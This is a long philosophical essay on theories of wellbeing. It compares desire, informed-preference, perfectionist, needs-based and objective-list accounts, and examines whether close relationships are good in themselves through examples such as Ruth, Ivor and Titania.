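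Ruth's past desires complicate matters further. At thirty she may have wanted to be surrounded by friends at sixty, but at sixty she does not want them. Brandt thought such changes were the fundamental difficulty for desire theories. Heathwood gives the example of someone who has wanted for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but dreads it when the day comes. It seems best for him not to jump, which suggests that past desires do not count. But if he would spend years regretting that he had not jumped, perhaps he should force himself. If Ruth will always be glad that she gave up her friends, her old hopes are only a weak objection to that choice, but she might yet come to wish that she had kept them.

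### Informed preferences

Many desire theorists respond to these cases by counting only what people would want if they were better informed. The idea goes back at least to John Stuart Mill, who thought that the better of two pleasures was the one that people acquainted with both would prefer. Henry Sidgwick considered the view that a person's good is what he would want if he could accurately foresee and imagine the consequences of every course open to him. Rawls adapted this view to plans of life.

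Brandt's version requires the person to be fully exposed to the available information and to keep it firmly and vividly in mind. Vividness matters because people can know a fact without it affecting what they want, as smokers often do. In 1979 Brandt proposed "cognitive psychotherapy" as a test of whether a desire is rational. The person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind, and the desire is rational if it survives.

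Information can remove desires or add them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives an example of each. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart but does not know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail, so getting what she wants would not benefit her. Someone else has no desire for pineapple but would benefit from eating it, because he would love it if he tried it.

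Adding desires causes a problem, however. The philosopher James Griffin supposed that he would want caviar if he fully appreciated its taste. Giving him caviar now would not benefit him, because he has not acquired the taste. Heathwood observes that a theory that says otherwise seems to abandon the resonance constraint, a main reason for accepting a desire theory.

Railton's account avoids this because it defines a person's good by what her informed self would want her actual self to want or pursue, not by what the informed self would want for herself. The informed self considers the person's actual situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. An informed Griffin might love caviar but see no point in feeding it to the uneducated Griffin. An informed Ruth might love large parties but, knowing how shy the actual Ruth is, want her to have lunch with one old friend.

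The informed self is now an adviser, and Ruth needs a reason to think the adviser would wish her well. Someone with vast knowledge and excellent taste might find her former self pathetic. One could stipulate that the adviser aims only at Ruth's good, but that makes the theory circular, because it then defines what is good for Ruth as what someone who wanted what is good for Ruth would want for her.

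### One point of view on many lives

It is also unclear whether anybody could be as well informed as these theories require. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal as a "birds-eye point of view" from which a person surveys all her possible lives and knows what living each would be like. Sobel (1994) argued earlier, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, that the approach is unworkable.

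To compare the monastery with the garden, the orphan monk has to know what each life is like. A description may not be enough, because some of what matters about a life of prayer, or about a marriage, is known only to people who have lived it. Suppose he could live each life in turn. If he is a gardener first, he will enter the monastery with memories of the world outside, so he will not learn what the monastery is like for someone who has known nothing else. If he forgets the garden before he becomes a monk, he can know each life from the inside, but he still cannot compare them.

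He might recover both sets of memories at the end. But by then he is neither the monk nor the gardener, and he has to judge with some particular temperament. He may prefer one life if he is devout and the other if he is restless, and more information will not help him decide which temperament to judge with. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". He compares the worry to a familiar one about Rawls's theory of justice, that the people who choose its principles are too abstract to choose anything.

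This problem is serious for theories that require *full* information about whole lives, but less serious for Fumagalli's more modest standard of accurate information and careful judgement. Ruth can learn that her friends miss her, and remember past dinners better, without living every life open to her. But the modest standard leaves some mistakes uncorrected. Someone who has had pleasant lunches but never a thirty-year friendship may have no good way to find out what she is missing.

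### Counting grass

Even fully informed people might not want sensible things. Rawls imagined a talented man whose only desire is to count blades of grass. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a brilliant Harvard mathematician knows all her options and still prefers to count grass. Informed-preference theories imply that counting grass is the best life for her, and Rawls accepted a similar conclusion about the man in his example.

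Some desire theorists hope that nobody who was fully informed would want to count grass or torture kittens. Heathwood sees no reason why information must remove such desires. He mentions a suspicion that people who expect it to are tacitly assuming that the informed person would lose any desire for things that are not good to get. If so, they believe that some things are good whether or not anyone desires them.

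His own reply is to accept that the counting benefits her. In his earlier paper he considers what calling it "pointless" might mean. She isn't counting for the sake of anything else, so it can't mean that the counting fails as a means to something. It also can't mean that the counting is morally neutral, since playing the piano is often morally neutral too. Perhaps it means that the counting lacks excellence. But lives can rank low in excellence or dignity and still be good for the people who live them, and we might well harm her by keeping her off the lawns. He says the same about a terrorist who delights in making children suffer. He thinks part of what outrages us is that such a terrible person is doing so well.

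The terrorist case is persuasive, because it is hard to complain that a villain is flourishing if he is not. The grass-counter case is less clear, because Heathwood treats achievement as something we can value in a life apart from wellbeing, whereas many list theorists think achievement is part of wellbeing. His description of the case will seem natural to people who already agree with him, but he gives the others little reason to change their minds.

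### Why idealize?

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), which Sobel summarizes and answers, the philosopher David Enoch asks why a desire theorist should care about informed desires. He compares desires with the reading on a watch. Charging the watch's batteries makes sense because the correct time does not depend on the watch. If the reading determined the time, there would be no such reason to improve the watch. Similarly, if Ruth's desires make things good for her, it is unclear why anyone should correct them first.

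Enoch concludes that desire theorists face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to count actual desires, but doing so gives the wrong answers. Counting informed desires gives better answers, but the obvious reason for doing so is that informed people are better at detecting what is good independently of their desires. He thinks it is not enough to reply that the informed theory fits our judgements, because one could in principle construct many theories that do. He is also unpersuaded by the fact that people ordinarily seek information before deciding what to want, because he thinks they do so believing there is an independent good to find. He concedes that his argument has less force against theorists who openly propose to revise that belief, and Sobel points out that many of the best-known informed-preference theorists do.

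Sobel answers that information gives people a more accurate understanding of the option they are considering. Testers who want to find out which ice cream someone likes best might cleanse her palate between flavors and change the order, so that she responds to the ice cream and not to the taste of toothpaste. They can do this without knowing which answer to expect or believing that some flavor is best for her regardless of what she likes.

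He also doubts that philosophers adopted informed preferences to get the answers they wanted. Critics often complain that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want, so anyone choosing a theory for its answers would have picked a more predictable procedure.

This is a good answer to the claim that desire theorists can have no reason to idealize. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart is responding to a marriage she has imagined, and it is reasonable to ask whether she would want the actual one. But this answer does not justify every part of the theories. Making the adviser benevolent, for example, does not improve anyone's understanding of the options. Ice cream is also a favorable example, because hardly anyone thinks that one flavor is better for a person than another apart from her liking it, whereas list theorists do think that friendship is better for her than solitude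 apart from her liking it.

### Wanting things because they are good

Behind these cases lies Aristotle's objection that people want things, such as writing a great novel, because they think them good. Spinoza held the opposite, that people deem things good because they desire them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with Aristotle and finds the idea that satisfying desires is what makes things good "on reflection, quite implausible". Applied to Ruth, the argument is roughly this:

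- Ruth wants friends because she thinks that friendship is good.
- If her wanting friends were what made friendship good for her, the explanation would run the other way.
- So her wanting friends is not what makes friendship good for her.

The desire theorist replied that Ruth's reason for wanting friends need not be what makes them good for her, as the example of money shows. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote because he thinks it is worth something, and it is worth something because people like him accept it. This is not contradictory, and economists do not conclude that banknotes must have some value of their own.

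"Good" is also ambiguous in the first premise. If it means "good for Ruth", the premise is often false. Ruth may want to see Ann because Ann is funny and kind, without thinking about her own benefit, and she would be a poor friend if she thought mainly about that. If "good" means that Ann's company is worth having, or that a novel would be a fine piece of work, a desire theorist can accept the premise, because her theory is about what is good *for* people. She may think that novels have aesthetic value regardless of what anyone wants.

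The way wanting feels does not decide the matter either. On Heathwood's account, to want something in the sense that matters is to find it appealing, and what appeals to us naturally strikes us as good. We would therefore expect desires to feel like responses to value whether or not a desire theory was true. Some desires involve no opinion about value at all. A thirsty baby, for example, wants milk without any view about whether it is worth wanting.

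So the argument raises an awkward point for desire theories but does not refute them. People sometimes have to decide what to want. For example, a young woman might be able to devote herself to music or to a large family, but not yet care much about either. She asks which is more worth caring about. A summative theorist can advise her to develop whichever desires will be stronger and easier to satisfy, but that sounds like an answer to a different question. The desire theorist may reply that her question has no other answer. A list theorist can take the question at face value, but then has to explain what would make either life good for her, other than the fact that she will want it.

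## What could make something good for a person, if not being wanted?

If friendship is good for Ruth whether or not she wants it, there ought to be a reason. Some philosophers who reject desire theories have looked for it in human nature, in human needs, or in what it makes sense to want for someone we care about. Others think that friendship, knowledge and other such goods have nothing in common except that they benefit people. Critics reply that an objective good of any of these kinds would be very odd, but they often confuse two meanings of "objective".

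### Two meanings of "objective"

Someone who calls friendship an objective good may mean that it benefits people whatever their attitudes towards it. Or she may mean that the claim "friendship benefits people" is objectively true, and would be true even if everyone disbelieved it. The second can be true without the first. Whether peanuts are bad for someone depends on her immune system, but it is still a fact, and her doctor can be wrong about it. Similarly, it might be an objective fact that what is good for Ruth depends entirely on her desires.

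A moral realist, who believes that some claims about value are true whatever anyone thinks of them, can hold a desire theory. Suppose a hermit loves his solitude, but all his neighbors are sure it is bad for him. The realist can say the neighbors are mistaken, because the hermit is getting what he wants and that is what benefits people.

An expressivist can also hold an objective list theory. Expressivists think that calling something good mainly expresses an attitude, such as approval, and does not describe a fact. An expressivist might approve of people having friends, including people who want none, and so say that friendship is good for Ruth whatever she prefers. He can add that it would still be good for her if he changed his mind, because he also disapproves of letting Ruth's good depend on his opinions. Hurka (2020), in *Against ‘Good For’/‘Well-Being’, for ‘Simply Good’*, leaves open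 whether claims about what is good for people describe a property outside the natural world or do not describe anything.

The claim that relational wellbeing is a real good that preference does not create is therefore mostly about attitudes. It means that friendship can benefit someone who has no preference for it, and that when it benefits someone who does, the preference is not the reason. A realist will add that this is a fact independent of anyone's opinion. An expressivist can accept all of this except, perhaps, the realist's account of what makes it a fact.

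### Human nature

The oldest proposal is that friendship is good for people because of what people are. Aristotle's version, known as the function argument, goes roughly like this:

- The good of anything with a function, or characteristic activity, lies in performing it well.
- The characteristic activity of human beings is exercising reason.
- Exercising reason well means exercising it in accordance with the virtues.
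- So the human good lies in exercising reason in accordance with the virtues.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Aristotle seems to conflate what is good for a person with what is morally good. One can agree that a virtuous man is a good example of humanity and still think that he would do better for himself by pursuing pleasure, power or honor. But much of the *Nicomachean Ethics* describes virtuous and vicious lives in detail, and Aristotle hopes that readers will see in the virtuous ones a nobility that is worth more to a person than anything else. Some readers do see it, but the descriptions persuade them, with little help from the premise about a human function.

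Philippa Foot revived the approach in *Natural Goodness* by comparing people with other living things. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats without joining the hunt is defective as a wolf. In the same way, human beings depend on trust and cooperation, so someone who cannot keep a promise is defective as a human being. The objection to Aristotle applies here too, because a wolf that is defective in this way may still eat better than the rest of the pack.

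Modern perfectionists usually speak of capacities rather than a single function. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) distinguishes a broad sense of "perfectionism", which covers any theory that lists goods such as knowledge and difficult achievements, from a narrower sense, which covers only theories that ground those goods in human nature. Only the narrower theories offer an explanation of why these things are good. Hurka's 1993 book *Perfectionism* defends one. He identified human nature with the properties that are essential to humans and found only in living things, and concluded that the good consists in physical health and the use of reason, both to understand the world and to act on it. Richard Kraut's theory, as Hurka describes it, starts from the idea that something is good for a living thing if it suits that thing, and identifies a creature's good with the full development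 of its capacities. Kraut adds that nothing is good for a person in itself unless she enjoys it.

On a theory of this kind, friendship would be good for Ruth because she has capacities for affection and shared activity that she cannot exercise alone. The theory also explains why different things are good for different creatures. *Prudential Perfectionism* gives the example that frisky play and hunting birds are good for a cat, while its owner does better with projects and relationships.

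But it is hard to say which capacities belong to human nature. If they are the ones only humans have, they include cooking and holding grudges across generations. If they are the ones all humans must have, they include taking up space. Bradford (2017), in *Problems for Perfectionism*, considers a more sophisticated version of this objection. Suppose biologists discovered that humans were essentially cruel. Few of us would feel any pressure to conclude that cruelty was good for people, yet we should feel some if human nature determined what was good for us. Bradford argues that the objection fails. A perfectionist might reply, for instance, that essentially cruel creatures would be so unlike us that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about what is good for them, just as we shouldn't rely on our own tastes to judge what is good for cats.

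Pain is harder to explain. A toothache is bad for the person who has it, but it need not stop her from reasoning, and her capacity to feel pain is working perfectly. Many minor pains don't interfere with any capacity. Even when someone does fail to exercise a capacity, that seems to leave her without a good, which is different from giving her something bad. Fletcher (2022), in *A Painful End for Perfectionism?*, examines several attempts to solve this problem, including Bradford's three-part theory. He finds her theory better than its predecessors, but still unable to account for every pain that is bad for someone.

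Perfectionists also have trouble accounting for the difference between succeeding and failing. Two scientists might reason equally brilliantly, but one reaches a false conclusion because of a faulty instrument. Both have exercised the same capacities to the same degree, yet only one has knowledge. Von Kriegstein argues that one form of perfectionism cannot produce a plausible list of goods, focusing on how its supporters account for knowledge and achievement. Friendship raises the same difficulty. If Ruth were devoted to people who secretly despised her, she might develop her capacity for affection as fully as someone with real friends.

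William Lauinger takes nearly the opposite view of a related case, discussed in Reichlin's *The Desirability of the Good* (2025), in which a friend defends you when other people are belittling you behind your back. Lauinger thinks that this does not directly benefit you, since it involves no capacity of yours, and that list theorists need perfectionism to avoid saying that it does. Reichlin thinks that you do benefit. If your friend had kept silent, she would have been disloyal, and you would have been deceived about the friendship. Reichlin's answer seems better, because if friendship is good for people, it is odd to count only what they contribute to it.

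A more general worry, which *Problems for Perfectionism* calls the deep problem, is why it would be good to develop human nature, even if we knew exactly what it was. Bradford answers that every theory of wellbeing faces a question like this. A desire theorist has to say why it is good to get what one wants, and a hedonist why it is good to feel pleasure. That is true, but the questions do not seem equally pressing. Hardly anyone in pain wonders why the pain matters, whereas someone who learns that she has an undeveloped capacity may well ask why she should develop it.

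Some perfectionists try to answer this question directly. *Thomistic Solution to the Deep Problem for Perfectionism* holds that Aquinas's philosophy gives the best possible explanation of why fulfilling one's nature is good. Aquinas thought that to be good is to be desirable, and that everything desires its own perfection. But this explanation helps only someone who accepts much of his metaphysics. *Prudential Perfectionism* proposes instead that what is good for a person is to flourish as a valuer, a being that values things, rather than as a human being. It is much easier to see why that would matter to her, but it makes her good depend again on her attitudes, so it may give less reason to think friendship is good for someone who does not value friends.

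### Needs and care

One might appeal to what people need, without a theory of their whole nature. The philosopher David Wiggins pointed out that needing, unlike wanting, does not depend on what a person thinks. A diabetic can need insulin without ever having heard of it. Sometimes "need" is relative to a purpose, as when Ruth needs a ladder to clear her gutters. In the sense that concerned Wiggins, she needs something if going without it would harm her in every way her life might realistically go. If Ruth needs friends in this sense, friendship may be good for her because it meets that need.

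The difficulty is with the word "harm". To harm Ruth is to make her worse off, so this explains what is good for her by what is bad for her, without explaining why it is bad. If living without friends would eventually make her ill, then friendship is good as a means to health, which nobody denies. A needs theorist who thinks that friendlessness is a harm in itself has to say what makes it one. The theorist could define harm independently, for example as damage to normal human functioning, but then the theory is a form of perfectionism.

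Needs may also not explain everything that is good for a person. Nobody needs to write a novel, but writing one could be among the best things in someone's life. A needs theorist can reply that people need some outlet for their abilities, and that for a few people that outlet is writing novels. This is reasonable, but the more broadly she defines needs, the less clear it is that people would be harmed if their needs went unmet.

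In *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), Stephen Darwall proposed that to be good for a person is to be what one ought to want for her sake, insofar as one cares for her. Suppose Ann is fond of Ruth and wonders what to hope for on her behalf. On Darwall's account, the right answer is what is good for Ruth. Ann is not asking what would be best for the world, and she need not be asking what Ruth would choose. The account also makes sense of people who have stopped caring about themselves. A severely depressed man can see that a meal would be good for him but see no reason to eat it, because he sees no reason to care about himself.

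Hurka thinks the account is circular, since to care for someone arguably just *is* to want what is good for her. Darwall would answer that care is a psychological state we can recognize without mentioning wellbeing. A small child who offers her toy to someone crying seems to care about him, though she may have no idea what it is for a life to go well. I think this is fairly good evidence for Darwall.

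However, the word "ought" may make the account circular again. Ann might want Ruth to confess to an old fraud because she cares about her, even though Ruth would lose a great deal by confessing. Ann may be right to want this, but confessing is not obviously good for Ruth. To distinguish such cases from those where what Ann ought to want for Ruth is good for Ruth, we may already have to know what is good for her.

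Darwall's proposal also doesn't specify what Ann ought to want for Ruth. If she ought to want whatever Ruth wants, the result is a desire theory. Darwall argued further that people do best in activities through which they appreciate things of real worth, and friendship is presumably one such activity. But then the worth of those things explains much of why the activities are good for people.

### A list with nothing in common

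Perhaps nothing explains why all these things are good. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights*, the legal philosopher John Finnis listed seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. He thought that these are good for human beings because of human nature, but that nobody learns that knowledge is good by studying human nature. He thought its goodness is self-evident to anyone who has wondered about something and found the answer.

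Critics complain that a list of goods explains nothing. If Ruth asks why friendship is good for her, telling her that it is on the list doesn't help. A theorist who can say no more than that seems unable to justify including friendship and leaving out stamp collecting.

Reichlin collects several replies from list theorists. Fletcher says that "all explanation stops somewhere", and that hedonists have little to say about why pleasure is good either. Christopher Rice replies that demanding one feature common to all goods begs the question against people who think there are several kinds. Andrew Moore holds that each good is its own good-maker, so friendship, for example, benefits people because it is friendship.

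These replies are fair on the question of explanation. A hedonist leaves one good unexplained and a list theorist leaves six or seven, which counts against the list only if a simpler theory fits the cases equally well. The charge of arbitrariness is more troubling, because the lists differ. Hooker's list in *The Elements of Well-Being* includes pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy, but not the appreciation of beauty. He tests each good by comparing two imagined lives that are as alike as possible except in that good. Reichlin includes aesthetic experience and health, and doubts that pleasure as such belongs. Both lists include friendship, but we would still want to know why it belongs.

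Reichlin offers a criterion. The things on the list are good because they are desirable, and something is desirable if and only if it meets five conditions:

- Most people want it most of the time.
- Most people who have it welcome it, even if they did not want it beforehand.
- The satisfaction it gives them lasts.
- People who have it without noticing the benefit can come to appreciate it.
- People miss it deeply when they lose it, even if they had hardly enjoyed it.

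Revenge fails the test because its satisfaction soon fades. Health passes the test because people see its value clearly when they fall ill, even if they seldom think about it while healthy. Friendship also passes. Shy people who never wanted friends often find that friends make their lives better once someone persuades them to try, and even reserved people may feel a terrible emptiness when everyone has left them.

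Reichlin denies that this is a desire theory with most people's desires in place of Ruth's, on the ground that people's desires reveal that friendship is good and do not make it good. But then the five conditions are evidence that something is good, and it is unclear how they explain why it is good, just as a rash may show that a child has measles but is not why she has it. The fourth condition also mentions a benefit, which is what we wanted to explain. Reichlin bases the conditions on the claim that human beings are social and intelligent animals, and that things like friendship and knowledge suit such animals. This explanation is very close to the perfectionist's. It avoids some of the perfectionist's commitments, such as a single ideal life for everyone or a special concern with what is unique to humans, but still leaves open why it is good for a social animal to have what suits it.

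So the criterion seems more useful for deciding what to put on the list than for explaining why those things are good. It still lets a list theorist say why she includes friendship and not revenge, and we can check some of her reasons by finding out what people want, enjoy and miss.

### Is anything good *for* anyone?

All these proposals assume that being good for someone is different from simply being good. G. E. Moore denied this in 1903, arguing that goodness itself cannot belong to a person. In his view, when I call something my own good, I can mean only that a thing I have is good or that my having it is good.

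The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the puzzle with two imaginary worlds. One contains only a beautiful painting by Vermeer, and the other contains only a person whose life is good for her. The second world seems better than an empty one. But if we call it good, we seem to add a second kind of value, when the only value in that world is the value her life has for her. One solution is to say, instead of calling the world good, that it contains a life that is good for someone, and that this gives us a reason to bring such a world about if we can. According to the encyclopedia, Moore's argument assumes what it sets out to prove, that "good" is the only evaluative notion we need.

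Hurka revived the challenge in a form that does not obviously assume this. Suppose someone believes that we ought to promote what is simply good, that only what is good for individuals is simply good, and that only pleasure is good for individuals. She concludes that we ought to promote only pleasure. But she could have reached the same conclusion by replacing the last two beliefs with the claim that only pleasure is simply good, and it is hard to see what this would leave out.

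She may answer that "good for" involves a relation to a person. If she means that pleasure is good *because* of its relation to Ruth, such as appealing to her or suiting her nature, Hurka agrees, but he points out that a relation can also make something good simply, and not just good for someone. Knowledge, for instance, involves a relation between someone's beliefs and the world. If she means instead that the resulting value is a value-for-Ruth, Hurka finds the idea mysterious, and it makes no difference to what we should care about or why.

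Kraut would rather give up the idea of "simply good". He describes a mathematician who teaches her son the subject only because it is good that mathematical knowledge should exist in him, and not because he will benefit or enjoy it. Kraut finds something chilly about her. Hurka agrees, but thinks this is because she cares too much about a lesser good, since her son's enjoyment is also simply good and probably better than the progress of mathematics. Hurka also argues that nobody can manage with "good for" alone. If one outcome is better for Ruth and another is better for Ann, and we can bring about only one, we need to know which is better, and this cannot mean better for one of them.

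In *Prudential Value and Impersonal Value*, Lin (2024) answers Hurka's arguments and makes a broader case against Moore. He takes Moore to hold that we can make sense of "good for" only by analyzing it in terms of what is simply good. An example that Hurka himself mentions gives one reason to side with Lin. Some people think it is good when a criminal gets the punishment he deserves. The punishment happens in his life, but nobody thinks it is good for him. Hurka suggests excluding such cases by adding a condition, such as that the person must want or enjoy the thing. But a list theorist who believes that friendship would benefit Ruth whether or not she wants or enjoys it can't accept that condition. The theorist needs another way to distinguish friendship from punishment, and the natural one is to say that friendship is good for Ruth and punishment is not good for the criminal.

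It would help to say what "good for" means. *An Analysis of Prudential Value* suggests that something is good for you if it contributes to the desirability of being in your position. This fits the case of the criminal, since we can be glad that he is in prison without thinking it at all desirable to be in his position. Still, in *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter*, Abma reviews the arguments over whether either of the two concepts in his title is incoherent or superfluous, and finds none of them decisive. He recommends looking at our considered judgments about particular cases instead.

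Even if Hurka is right, the dispute about Ruth remains. We would have to ask whether her having friends is simply good, and whether it is good because she wants them. Desire theorists and list theorists would give the same answers they give now.

### Strange facts and how to know them

J. L. Mackie's argument from queerness (1977) is meant to show that there are no objective values. He thought that an objective value would have to give anyone who knew about it a reason to pursue it, whatever she wanted, and perhaps also move her to pursue it. Nothing that scientists study is like this. It is also hard to see how such a value would be connected to ordinary facts. For example, two people may eat together, confide in each other and help each other move house. If it is a further fact that this is good for them, what connects that fact to the others? We would also apparently need a special faculty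 to detect such facts.

Ruth's desires are ordinary psychological facts and are not mysterious in this way, but the fact that getting what she wants would be *good* for her is not an ordinary psychological fact. If it gives Ann a reason to help Ruth, even when Ann doesn't feel like helping, then a realist who holds a desire theory believes in the kind of fact that Mackie rejected. The desire theorist believes in one basic fact of this kind, about desire, while a list theorist believes in several.

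She could avoid this problem by returning to the bold view that being good for Ruth just *is* being desired by Ruth. But Hurka points out that if this is a definition, nothing follows from it about what anyone has reason to do. It would also make hedonism and list theories false by definition, though it seems someone could hold those views without misunderstanding the words. A more careful version treats the claim as a discovery, like the discovery that water is H₂O, but perfectionists can treat their own claim the same way. Expressivism also avoids strange facts, and both sides can adopt it.

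A realist can also answer Mackie directly by finding other things that we accept and that are equally odd, which Mackie himself thought would be the best reply. Numbers are a possible example, since they have no location or effects, yet we seem to know a great deal about them. Reasons for belief may be a better one. If the evidence shows that the bridge is unsafe, Ruth has a reason to believe it, even if she would rather not. Someone who rejects all reasons that do not depend on desires will find it awkward to say that we ought to believe Mackie's conclusion.

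Desire theories still have the advantage of satisfying the resonance constraint, whereas a list theorist has to allow that Ruth could recognize a good and feel nothing. Many realists do not mind this, because they think people can see the point of things that do not move them.

The problem of how we know what is good for a person is more evenly shared among the theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that list theorists can decide what to include only by reflective judgment, or intuition, but that every other theory of wellbeing has to rest on reflective judgment too. No experiment could show that getting what one wants is good for one. Desire theorists defend their view by judging cases like the grass-counter and the experience machine, as their opponents do. People who rely on intuition can still argue, since an argument can help others see something they had missed. Finnis,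 for instance, observed that someone who seriously argues that truth is not worth having presumably thinks that this claim, at least, is worth knowing.

List theories depend on more separate judgments than desire theories do. Once we accept a desire theory, we can find out what is good for Ruth by investigating what she wants. A list theorist needs a separate judgment about each item on the list, and more judgments about how much each item counts. These judgments may also be unreliable. Our ancestors survived by living in groups, so we would probably believe that friendship was good for people whether or not it was. If so, the fact that so many philosophers put friendship on their lists is only weak evidence that it belongs there. But a similar explanation may apply to our belief that getting what we want is good for us, so desire theorists should be cautious about using this argument.

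Knowing what is good might also matter less than realists suppose. Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025) defends a realist account of value and rejects skepticism about it. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) suggests that we may not even need to know what is good to settle what to do. Someone who rings an old friend because she misses her has not first had to establish that friendship is good, and if she had, we might feel that she had had one thought too many. Clarke-Doane thinks only a certain kind of non-cognitivist avoids the problem, by treating the question of what one ought to do as the question of what to do. His doubt applies to realists whether or not they think a person's good depends on what she wants. Ruth might know that ringing Ann would satisfy her strongest desires and be good for her, and still have to decide whether to ring her.

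## Are close relationships good in themselves?

Friendship is on nearly every objective list of what makes a life good, but it may not belong there. Friends bring people pleasure, knowledge, help and encouragement, and perhaps they do no other good. Friendship would then be valuable only as a means, like money, and someone who got as much pleasure and knowledge from other sources would be no worse off without friends. Brad Hooker and Roger Crisp have debated this question, starting from an example that Crisp took from Shakespeare.

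Hooker accepts that a life without friends can be a good one. In *Deep personal relationships, value, merit, and change* (2022), he adds that a friendship might be good in itself for someone and still do them more harm than good, for instance by getting in the way of their work.

### What a deep relationship is

The debate is about deep personal relationships, which include close friendships, romances and some family ties. Hooker (2021), in *Does Having Deep Personal Relationships Constitute an Element of Well-Being?*, says that in these relationships each person understands many sides of the other's personality and character and has strong affection for the other. Both the understanding and the affection have to last for a significant time. Strong affection for someone requires being pleased when things go well for them, wanting to benefit and not harm them, tending to interpret what they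 do favorably, and at least sometimes acting for their good.

This definition does not require promises, because a couple can marry without knowing or liking each other much, and two people can be devoted without ever having said so. It also does not require friends to put each other ahead of other people, because two castaways who believe that nobody else exists might still be willing to die for each other.

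The definition does not require a shared history. People nearly always come to understand each other by doing things together, but Hooker imagines that Sarah and Anne learn about each other entirely from books and reports. He thinks they could know each other well enough for a deep relationship. Hurka (2006), in *Value and Friendship*, suggests the opposite. It seems wrong to call two people friends if they have only read about each other in the newspaper, even if each cares more about the other than about anyone else.

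### Two lives

Hooker's main argument uses the test he applies to every item on his list. He compares two possible futures for Ruth that contain the same amounts of pleasure, important knowledge, significant achievement and autonomy, but only one contains deep relationships. That future seems better for her, and the natural explanation is that deep relationships are good for people in themselves.

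One might doubt that anyone can imagine this. Even when told that the friendless Ruth has just as much pleasure, readers may picture her eating alone on her birthday and feel sorry for her. They would then be responding to a difference in pleasure that the example was supposed to exclude.

Hooker gives two reasons for thinking that the other goods could be equal. Friends bring pain as well as pleasure, since Ruth will suffer when Ann is hurt and grieve if the friendship ends. Friends also take up time, while the friendless Ruth can spend her evenings learning Greek or restoring a harpsichord. What she gains might exactly balance the pleasure, knowledge and achievement that the other Ruth gets from her friends.

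This shows that two such lives are possible. It doesn't quite show that our judgment responds only to the difference between them, because most of us have learned to associate friendlessness with misery and may not be able to set that association aside. But most thought experiments about wellbeing, including the experience machine, have the same problem.

A more important limitation of the test is that Hooker holds four goods equal but not how far Ruth gets what she wants. If she wants friends, as most people do, the life with friends probably satisfies more of her desires, and a desire theorist can agree that it is better for her. To rule out this explanation, we would have to suppose that the friendless Ruth satisfies her desires to the same extent, either because she does not want friends or because she gets enough of the other things she wants to make up for not having them. A desire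 theorist will then say that the two lives are equally good. Some people will still think that the life with friends is better, but they will probably be less confident. So the test is a fairly strong argument against hedonism but a much weaker one against desire theories.

### The deceived friend

Suppose Ivor has known Natasha for years, and everything he has seen convinces him that she wants his life to go well for his own sake. In fact, she cares how he is doing only when it affects something else she wants. Hooker says that they do not have a deep relationship, even though Ivor thinks they do. The problem is that Natasha does not have the affection for Ivor that a deep relationship requires, not simply that Ivor has a false belief. People can be close friends even if one of them wrongly thinks the other is brave.

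Ivor may never find out, and his evenings with Natasha may be as pleasant as evenings with a real friend would have been. If so, a hedonist has to say that he is no worse off. The hedonist could claim that the pleasures of friendship are of a special and higher kind, but this would not help, because Ivor seems to have those pleasures too. The hedonist's best reply is probably that we mistake a moral complaint about Natasha, that she has treated Ivor badly, for a judgment about how well his life is going.

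A desire theorist can treat Ivor like the wife who never discovers her husband's affair. He wants a real friend and does not have one, so on this view he lacks a benefit.

The pleasant evenings presumably still do Ivor some good. Hooker (2024), in *Fittingness and well-being*, describes Amir, who lived three hundred years ago and whose sister, Nur, had moved to the other side of the world. Her letters described a happy family and many friends. In truth she was miserable and almost friendless, but Amir died without learning this. Hooker thinks that Amir's joy at his sister's good fortune was good for him, even though she had none. So the question about Ivor is whether a real friend would have given him something more.

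It is hard to answer this by comparing Ivor with a man who has a real friend, because Ivor is also badly mistaken about an important part of his life. That alone makes his life worse if knowledge is on the list. To isolate friendship, we should give the other man an equally important false belief, perhaps about his talent as a singer. His life still seems better than Ivor's.

### Titania and Bottom

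In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, Oberon uses a magic juice to make Titania fall in love with the first creature she sees, Bottom. In his 2018 lecture "Against Partiality", Crisp added a second man, Top, whom Titania sees next. If she had seen Top first, she would have loved him instead. Crisp was arguing against the idea that we have moral reasons to favor the people we love, but Hooker noticed that the example could also count against including close relationships on the list of things that are good in themselves. Titania's love seems too arbitrary to be worth anything in itself, and Crisp thought it would make no difference if Oberon made Bottom love her back. On this view, love is good for people only as a means, for instance to pleasure.

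Hooker could reply that Titania and Bottom don't have a deep relationship because they barely know each other. Crisp's second version of the story blocks this reply. In it, Titania, Top and Bottom have known one another for years without any special affection before Oberon uses the juice on Titania and Bottom. If the effect lasts, the two have everything that Hooker's definition requires. Hooker accepts that their relationship is deep, so he has to explain whether it is good for them.

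The arbitrariness of a relationship does not by itself seem to affect its value much. People often become friends because a teacher sat them together or because they missed the same train. A scientist may make a discovery only because someone left a window open, but the discovery is still an achievement. If relationships lost their value whenever they could easily have been with someone else, few would have any value.

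Perhaps the problem with Titania's love for Bottom is that a magic juice caused it, since love does not normally begin that way. Hooker thinks this reply commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a thing must share the features of whatever produced it. Titania's love is neither rational nor autonomous when she wakes up, but if she and Bottom go on to love each other for twenty years, how it began may no longer matter. Many good marriages began with an attraction that was no more sensible. For example, Jack may have fallen for Jill because she looked like his favorite movie character.

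Another reply is that Titania and Bottom lack commitment. Their relationship might be valuable in itself if they planned their lives around each other and treated each other's wellbeing as a strong reason for action. Hooker agrees that a deep relationship involves commitment, if commitment means only the concern already part of affection. But when he adds further commitment to the story, his reaction does not change. If Bottom is a dreadful man, it is hard to see how Titania would be better off for planning her life around him.

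### Deserving affection

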